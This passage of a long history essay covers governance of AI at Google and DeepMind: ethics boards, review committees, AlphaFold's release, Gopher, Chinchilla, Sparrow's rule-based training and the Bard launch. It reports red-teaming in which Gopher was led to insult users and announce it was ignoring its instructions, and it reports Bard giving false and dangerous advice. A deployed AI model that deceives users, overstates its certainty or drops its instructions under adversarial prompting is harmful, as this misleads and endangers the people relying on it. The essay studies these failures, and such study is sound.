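| 2017 | Ethics & Society | DeepMind staff, with outside advisers | Research |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles review | Google staff and executives | Could hold back a product |
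| 2019 | Google's outside council | Eight outsiders | Recommend |
| By 2021 | Institutional Review Committee | Rotating experts from many fields | Review projects; power to refuse unclear |
| 2023 | Responsibility and Safety Council | Chaired by senior DeepMind staff | Review projects; power to refuse unclear |
| 2023 | AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Recommend |

### The ethics board in the sale contract

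The contract behind the ethics board stayed secret for five years. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, under the control of an Ethics Board. One source told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control. Another said that all three founders, Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

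By Hodson's account, the board could have overruled Google over AGI, but it had no say over the systems that DeepMind built along the way. Hodson does not explain who would decide whether a system counted as AGI. Google could have put a powerful language model into all its products without calling it AGI. The arrangement also protected DeepMind from Google more than it protected the public, because the founders wanted to build AGI and would have been judging their own work.

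An ethics council did meet at least once. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, it met at Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. It is unclear how this council was related to the board in the contract.

Suleyman was the founder who pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, but he lacked political skill, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. The claim that Suleyman pressed hardest is fairly believable, because the book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and might be expected to credit him instead.

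### The failed bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get a stronger guarantee. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had asked Google for an independent legal structure, possibly a form of company used by non-profits, and that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis told staff that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

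DeepMind's losses weakened its founders' position in seeking independence from Google. The company lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, only £54 million. An independent DeepMind would still have needed Google's cash and computers, so the founders were asking Google to pay for research it would no longer control.

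Hassabis had some informal power. Hodson listed the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers to him, when they could have gone to Facebook or Apple; the good publicity that DeepMind brought Google; and the sympathy of Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive. But Page gave up that job in December 2019, before the talks ended. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Because this influence depended on individuals, it was less secure for DeepMind than a legal right would have been.

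Independence from Google might not have made DeepMind much safer. OpenAI's non-profit board had legal control of the company, but some of its directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. An independent DeepMind would at least have been freer to ignore Google's need for a competing product.

### Outsiders who could speak but not decide

DeepMind was much more open with the reviewers of its health business, which supplied hospitals with an app called Streams. According to the first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), the nine reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They had a budget of £50,000 a year, set their own agenda and hired their own experts. Suleyman wrote that he had wanted people who could be angry and critical.

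The criticism had some effect. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that DeepMind had dealt with some minor security weaknesses, put new hospital contracts on its website and greatly improved its work with patients. The panel still thought DeepMind told the public too little about its relationship with Google, a complaint it had also made the year before.

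In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind Health. Hodson found that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. The review panel would also close. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* attributes the closure to DeepMind having designed the panel for a British business that would now be part of a global one.

One reviewer, Mike Bracken, had already quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. Hodson's sources said Bracken had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, thought its freedom to speak openly was more radical than the powers Bracken wanted, because company directors have to keep secrets.

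Huppert was right that publicity could get a contract published or a security fault fixed, but publicity could not stop Google from taking over the business. Bracken's proposal would at least have given the reviewers a formal part in running it. The terms agreed in 2018 also limited the reviewers' independence. The head of DeepMind's applied work had the final say on new reviewers, and DeepMind wanted five working days' notice of anything they planned to publish outside the annual report. The app under scrutiny did not use AI at the time, but displayed alerts from a standard National Health Service formula.

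DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit, which opened in October 2017, planned to carry out and fund research on how AI affects society, with advice from outside fellows (DeepMind, 2017). This research could inform product decisions, but the announcement did not give the unit a role in making them.

Google's own outside advisory council was much shorter-lived. Google launched the eight-member council on March 26, 2019, to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition, according to CDRinfo's *Google Disolves Recently Announced AI Ethics Council* (2019). The council was to meet four times that year. Fortune (2019) reported that staff objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Thousands signed a petition to remove her. The inclusion of another member, who ran a drone company, revived an earlier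 dispute about military work. Google cancelled the council after little more than a week, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

The staff who signed the petition had no formal authority over the council, but they ended it before it could give any advice. Google's employees evidently had leverage over the company that its advisers lacked. They used it to dispute who should advise the company, so the episode isn't evidence that they could have stopped a product.

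### Reviews inside the companies

Google's internal reviews had more practical power. In June 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a set of AI Principles and began checking new projects against them. Specialists handled most cases, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest. That December Google said it had carried out more than 100 reviews and had decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service for the time being. Here the review process held back a product, though the executives who made the final decision also ran the business. In 2023 a manager reportedly overrode the reviewers' assessment of the risks of Google's chatbot, Bard.

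DeepMind had its own principles, which ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and an Institutional Review Committee to apply them. The committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating membership included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release*, wrote that members would suggest which work "to change or slow" and which projects needed more outside advice. The Next Web (2023) gave a similar description. Neither account explains what happened if a project team rejected a suggestion, or gives an example of the committee refusing a release.

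Some researchers complained to Hodson that papers also had to pass several layers of internal approval, which DeepMind thought necessary partly to avoid frightening the public about AGI. A company that controls publication can hold back dangerous details or bad news, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which it has held back.

After DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, the Responsibility and Safety Council did much the same work as the review committee. Belias (2024), in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, wrote that it evaluated Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from more powerful systems. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that Legg led this second council and that it made recommendations on safety measures, which suggests an advisory role.

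A committee that judges projects against company principles also loses much of its power to object when the company changes those principles. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons. By August 2026 DeepMind staff had been through what Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) called a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts".

### How DeepMind released AlphaFold

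The release of AlphaFold is the best-documented decision by DeepMind's review committee. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which helps biologists understand what the protein does and design drugs that act on it. As DeepMind prepared for a 2020 protein-prediction contest, it realised the system might solve a problem scientists had worked on for 50 years, and it then had to decide how much to publish.

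DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The most serious question was whether AlphaFold, alone or with other technology, would help someone make a harmful protein. The experts persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers remained, but that future systems would need their own assessments. Many of them argued strongly for free access.

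The experts also changed how DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, since a biologist might rely on a wrong shape. The experts thought these were worth keeping as long as users could see how uncertain each one was, so DeepMind kept them and labelled each part of a structure with a confidence score. The experts were also worried that free access would mostly help well-funded fields, so DeepMind sought partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases.

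The committee endorsed a set of releases on this basis. In July 2021 DeepMind published two papers in *Nature*, released the code, and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database began with human proteins and other selected sets, and covered more than 200 million structures by 2022. Hassabis told TIME in 2022 that the assessment had found the benefits "far outweigh any risks". Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote in September 2022 that they knew of no misuse.

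Releasing AlphaFold was an easier decision than releasing a chatbot. AlphaFold did one job, and biologists had an established contest for measuring its performance. Protein experts could consider a specific way it might cause harm and identify the obstacles, which is harder with a chatbot because users can ask it about anything. AlphaFold also gave fairly reliable confidence scores with its answers. The stakes were higher in one respect, because DeepMind could not take the code back once people had copied it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

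Commercial pressure was also much weaker. DeepMind wanted scientific credit, biologists wanted the data, and no large business depended on the launch date. The committee approved a release that almost everyone involved wanted, so AlphaFold is almost no evidence that it could stop one. AlphaFold is good evidence that the committee could improve a release, because the committee's best-documented effect was to make this one more complete. About eight months passed between the contest results and publication, but writing and peer review would have taken much of that time anyway.

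DeepMind was more restrictive with some later biology models. In 2023 it published the code for AlphaMissense, which helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Its responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert assessed that decision, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. The article expresses doubt that biosecurity could explain the tighter limits on AlphaFold 3 in 2024, given what DeepMind had published before. By then Hassabis also ran Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with a commercial interest in the model, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether the limits were for safety or commercial reasons.

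### Where the safety researchers fitted in

DeepMind's technical safety researchers, whose work included *AI Safety Gridworlds* and studies of goal misgeneralisation, did not run these committees. Legg, a DeepMind founder, was the main link between the two. He reportedly sat on the Ethics Board, sponsored the technical safety group and later led the AGI Safety Council. The Institutional Review Committee included "safety experts", but DeepMind did not name them in its account of AlphaFold. They may have come from the alignment group or specialised in another field, such as biosecurity.

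It is also unclear how much the group's research influenced the committees before 2023. Most of the group's papers were about small test worlds or future systems, so a committee could not have used them to decide whether to release AlphaFold. Committees could use the group's later tests for dangerous abilities and the Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 in release decisions.

Shah described a more receptive company in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and Trying to Fairly Hear Out Both AI Doomers and Doubters* (2023), an interview with 80,000 Hours. Some colleagues had thought of DeepMind mainly as a place to do interesting research, but as language models improved, AGI began to feel real to them and they listened more to arguments about risk. DeepMind also had a commercial reason to be receptive, because alignment work had become a bottleneck. The company could build capable models but was less sure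 it could make them behave well enough to be useful products.

Shah expected most of his impact to come from advising an AI company, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. He thought it quite plausible that a company would use a poor method even when a cheaper and better one existed, because it had not asked the right people. A safety team can prevent such mistakes without formal authority. Advice helps much less when the safer method costs money or delays a launch.

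By December 2025 Shah was more concerned with putting good ideas into practice. He told Wiblin that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, speaking many languages, running quickly and being safe. These all depend on a single set of parameters, so a change that makes the model safer may unexpectedly make it worse at something else. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, even when staff agree on many more. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't fix everything.

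For this reason Shah advised people outside the companies to treat them as apathetic rather than hostile. He believes DeepMind cares about safety, and pointed out that it had paid for an AGI safety team for years without having to. But he thinks anyone who wants a change should spell out exactly what to do and show that it won't harm anything else the company needs. His team now needs people who will build an obvious safeguard and get it into the product more than it needs people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

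This explains why a safety measure might take months to reach Gemini, but it explains less convincingly why the company makes time for only a few such measures. Every other requirement competes for the same engineers, and executives decide which ones matter most.

Shah described one check that can stop a release. Before every launch, staff test whether the model will, for example, help write a suicide note or incite violence, and "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". He did not say who sets the limit or whether an executive can waive it. Such failures would embarrass Google soon after a launch, so the company also has a strong business reason to take the results seriously. Shah thought testing for dangerous abilities before every launch was less important, because abilities grow fairly predictably from one model to the next.

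Shah also opposed firm safety commitments, arguing that the best methods keep changing. A few years earlier, many researchers wanted to add alignment papers to a model's training data so that it could help with their work. Many now want to remove them, because a model might learn to imitate a malicious AI or to evade safeguards it has read about. That is a good reason not to promise a particular method, but a weaker objection to a promise about who may stop a release, since new research on training data would give a company little reason to change that.

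## DeepMind's unreleased language models and Google's launch of Bard

DeepMind made AlphaFold freely available in 2021 but did not release its large language models to the public, including Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which it built between 2020 and 2022. Google was also holding back its chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google released a rival, Bard, less than four months later, against the advice of two of its reviewers.

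### Gopher and the list of harms

Gopher had 60% more parameters than GPT-3. DeepMind dated the model to December 2020 but did not describe it publicly until a year later, when *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported its results on 152 tasks. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. The gains were largest in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking, and smaller in mathematics and logic.

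Rae and colleagues listed DeepMind's researchers as Gopher's intended users and wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly." They thought nobody should build applications on it without further work on safety and fairness. When they gave Gopher a sample conversation to imitate, it became a passable chatbot, but it gave a wrong answer to a famous equation, named the wrong winner of a tennis tournament and then said it had no uncertainty about its answers. Perez's automated red teaming got the same chatbot to insult users and repeat discriminatory jokes, sometimes after announcing that it was ignoring its instructions.

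Safety researchers had wanted DeepMind to build such a model. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate while at OpenAI, was the paper's last author and the contact for questions about Gopher. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all need a model that can follow a human discussion, and Rae and colleagues called this safety research a central motivation for their work. They expected to address many harms after the initial training, partly by releasing models in stages. No public document shows that the safety researchers were responsible for keeping Gopher private.

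In the same month, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which sorted 21 risks into broad areas. One area covers discrimination, toxic language and models that work less well for some social groups, and another covers deliberate misuse. The list let developers plan for failures they had not yet seen, and the team behind Sparrow drew on it the following year.

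### Chinchilla

In early 2022 DeepMind published its research on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher. The research showed that AI companies had been training many of their best models inefficiently, usually by making them too large for the amount of text they learned from. It also explained how to get more capability from the same computing power.

Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the research would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use it to release stronger systems without safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired the review committee and said disagreements went to DeepMind's executives for a final decision.

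DeepMind therefore kept the model but published the method for training it, which was probably more useful to its rivals. A company with enough chips could apply the result to its next large model. Publishing was reasonable if others already knew the result, but in a fast-moving field that defence can justify publishing almost anything.

### How Sparrow worked

DeepMind announced Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla, in September 2022. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained it with RLHF and added two things to the usual method (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They divided good behaviour into 23 written rules, such as not making threats, not claiming to have feelings and not offering financial advice. They also let the model search the web and show the passage it had relied on.

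People helped train Sparrow in two ways. In some conversations, they chose the best of several replies, and these choices trained a reward model in the usual way. In others, they received a single rule and tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it. A second reward model learned from those conversations to estimate the chance that Sparrow had broken a given rule.

People agreed with each other more when asked whether Sparrow had broken a specific rule than when asked whether it had said anything harmful. Their judgements scored 0.53 and 0.37 respectively, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Specific rules also led testers to try attacks they would otherwise have neglected, such as asking for financial advice.

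To answer a user, Sparrow drafted eight replies, four with search results and four without, and showed the one with the highest combined score:

score = exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(m)) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated chance that the reply follows one of the n rules. The first part is 0.5 for an average reply and 0.73 for a reply one point better. The second part is a type of average across the rules. If a reply has a 99% chance of following each of 23 rules, the second part is 0.99. If the chance for one of those rules drops to 5%, the second part only falls to 0.87. A reply that is one point better than average but almost certainly breaks a rule would therefore score 0.64, which is higher than the score of about 0.5 for an average reply that follows every rule.

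When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Testers who tried to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues found that raters preferred Sparrow to versions of Chinchilla that had only a written prompt, and that Sparrow followed the rules better.

The raters did not check whether the source was right, so a supported answer could still be false. In a separate check of 100 ordinary conversations, the researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but warned that anyone looking for mistakes would easily find some.

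The 8% is an average, and the training did not help with every rule. Sparrow remained weak on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these subjects, partly to protect the testers from distressing material. Web searches also gave Sparrow convincing pages to support medical advice or a bigoted opinion.

Rules also miss harms that appear only across many answers. Each of Sparrow's answers could comply with the rule against stereotypes even if its answers about notable scientists rarely mentioned a woman. On one set of ambiguous questions about social groups, training raised the bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 1 would mean always choosing the stereotype. This was probably mostly because the trained model gave fewer "don't know" answers.

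Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules needed substantial expansion and refinement before real-world use, so DeepMind had a sound technical reason not to release Sparrow in September 2022. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had many of the same weaknesses and did not cite sources.

### Hassabis on caution

TIME published its interview with Hassabis on January 12, 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said. He compared some people in AI to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. The interviewer later wrote in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) that they had spoken a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the warning was not an excuse for having fallen behind.

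By the time the article appeared, DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a test with a limited group of users, sometime in 2023. Hassabis said it was right to be cautious about features such as citing sources, which ChatGPT lacked. He also suggested that AI companies might soon have to publish their findings less openly, because some readers, including nation states, took the knowledge and contributed nothing.

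In February 2023, Demis Hassabis said DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). On March 2, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported his view that developers should be "bold and responsible". It also reported that a wider release of Sparrow was still expected that year, but DeepMind never released it to the public.

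### Google's own chatbots

Google had been refusing requests to release a chatbot since before DeepMind trained Gopher. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and Google described it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the team asked to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness.

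Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021, Pichai showed recordings of it speaking as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google published a technical account, *LaMDA* (2022). Like Sparrow's developers, the team had people judge replies against individual safety rules, but unlike them it did not use reinforcement learning.

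De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, tried to get it into Google Assistant and requested a public demonstration. Executives let the Assistant team experiment with it but would not open it to the public. Pichai asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character, which launched its own chatbots the next year.

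Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed the chatbot was sentient. He said the company dropped the plan because his claim was causing internal controversy. Google later fired him, and he is the only named source for this story.

Google explained that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day, and Sparrow's results support that. But Google was less consistent about the dangers of language models than its refusals suggest. In 2020, the year it announced Meena, it blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on those dangers. Both soon lost their jobs, according to a *New York Times* investigation republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google said the research was not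 rigorous enough and denied firing Gebru.

### Code red and Bard

In December 2022 Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Grant and Metz of the *New York Times* reported that the company had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Pichai also brought founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin into several meetings about the response, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

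Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that the *Times* reviewed, Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles, described his message as "This is the company priority." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Google scored products on their readiness in several areas. In December, Gennai prepared her own staff for compromises, telling them that a score of 80% or 85% for fairness might be enough for a launch, though child safety still had to reach 100%. Bloomberg reported this in April 2023, drawing on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal republished the article as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

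On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. Its first demonstration included a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had warned weeks earlier that moving too quickly could damage the company's reputation, according to *Chatbots Got Big—and Their Ethical Red Flags Got Bigger*.

One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee asked Google not to launch Bard, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

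In March, two of Gennai's reviewers assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she had overruled the assessment. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. She had then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with safeguards and disclaimers. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to proceed.

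The sources were anonymous, and Gennai may be right that she added risks to the assessment. But her own defence confirms that the people who assessed Bard had no say in whether Google launched it, which matters more. Google also said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. Bard's reviewers worked for Google rather than DeepMind, and the published accounts of the launch do not mention DeepMind's safety researchers.

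Google opened Bard to some users on March 21. An Associated Press review carried by Fortune (2023) found it tamer than Bing, with none of the hostile or romantic outbursts that had embarrassed Microsoft. Google's caution probably helped, but a polite chatbot can still give dangerous advice, for example about scuba diving.

Hassabis took charge of the combined laboratory when DeepMind merged with Google Brain in April. About five months after ChatGPT's launch, he told the historian Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime," as quoted in *Book review*. The laboratory released Gemini that December as a model for Google's products. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Hassabis came to see Gemini as part of the research towards AGI instead of a distraction from it.

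### Why they had waited

Before ChatGPT, concern for safety, fear for the business, academic habits and slow procedures would each have led the companies to keep their language models unreleased. Once a competitor had released a chatbot, the companies' response would be expected to depend on which of these was the cause.

| Explanation | Expected response to a rival's launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
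| Conviction about safety | Keep the same standards, even if that means being late | Google accepted a lower fairness score; DeepMind did not release Sparrow |
| Fear for reputation and search revenue | Launch once waiting costs more, while protecting the brand and search | Google launched Bard separately from search and called it an experiment |
| Research culture | Respond late, then reorganise around products | Google reassigned staff and merged its laboratories |
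| Slow bureaucracy | Stay slow unless executives intervene | Walker ordered staff to speed up, and Bard launched within four months |

Google's behavior best fits a fear for its reputation and revenue. Digital advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. By December 2022 chatbots were no safer, but Google had more to lose by waiting. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public would forgive faults in anything called an experiment. Fortune (2023) reported in May that the company was still wary of changing search itself.

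Someone who sincerely believed in caution could also have supported releasing Bard, because keeping it private would have prevented less harm once anyone could get bad advice from ChatGPT. But that argument doesn't justify accepting a lower score for fairness or keeping reviewers from saying that a product isn't ready.

Before the code red, bureaucracy could make it so hard for Google's engineers to get access to the company's most advanced models that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Executives removed much of this bureaucracy within weeks once they wanted to, so the delays had mostly reflected their priorities.

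DeepMind's motives are harder to separate. Hassabis had argued for caution before ChatGPT, and he later said he would have preferred to leave the technology in the laboratory for longer and do more work like AlphaFold. But someone who preferred science to products would probably say the same. He told Fulterer that his "research soul" was disappointed by how inelegant the solution to language was. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) writes that DeepMind never saw language models as the only route to AGI and was therefore blindsided by ChatGPT. Some Google researchers had a similar attitude. "We're not in this to get the 'likes' and the clicks, right?" Zoubin Ghahramani said in November 2022, according to MarketBeat (2023).

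The Chinchilla paper is the best test of the two explanations. DeepMind lost little by withholding a chatbot, because it had no consumer business, but withholding the paper would have meant giving up scientific credit, which it valued highly. It published the paper despite knowing the risk. That favours research culture as the main explanation, although Hassabis's concern about safety seems genuine.

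### What the restraint achieved

Google's refusals may have delayed the race to release chatbots more than any other decision of the period. If it had launched Meena in 2020 or LaMDA in 2021, competitors might have started to respond one or two years earlier, when methods for training chatbots to behave well were much less developed. Suleyman, who later ran Microsoft's AI business, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to Kelly of ITPro. But the effect of an earlier launch is a guess, and Meena might have attracted as little public attention as GPT-3 did in its first two years.

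Safety and ethics staff deserve some credit for that delay, since Google's leaders cited the AI Principles when they refused to release Meena. But they also had a profitable search engine to protect, and would probably have hesitated anyway. DeepMind's decision to keep Gopher private mattered less, because customers could already use GPT-3.

The extra time helped research somewhat. Sparrow showed that people could train a chatbot with specific written rules, and OpenAI used written rules in a related way for GPT-4. But Google seems to have had no settled plan for keeping its standards if a rival launched first, and it had to decide under pressure how much bias to accept and how much weight to give its reviewers. It had also lost De Freitas and Shazeer, whose new company released chatbots to the public before Google did.

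The commercial disadvantage of being late turned out to be temporary. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of competition from Gemini (Goldman, 2025). Google could probably have spent a few more months fixing the faults its testers had found in Bard, though its executives could not have known that in March 2023.
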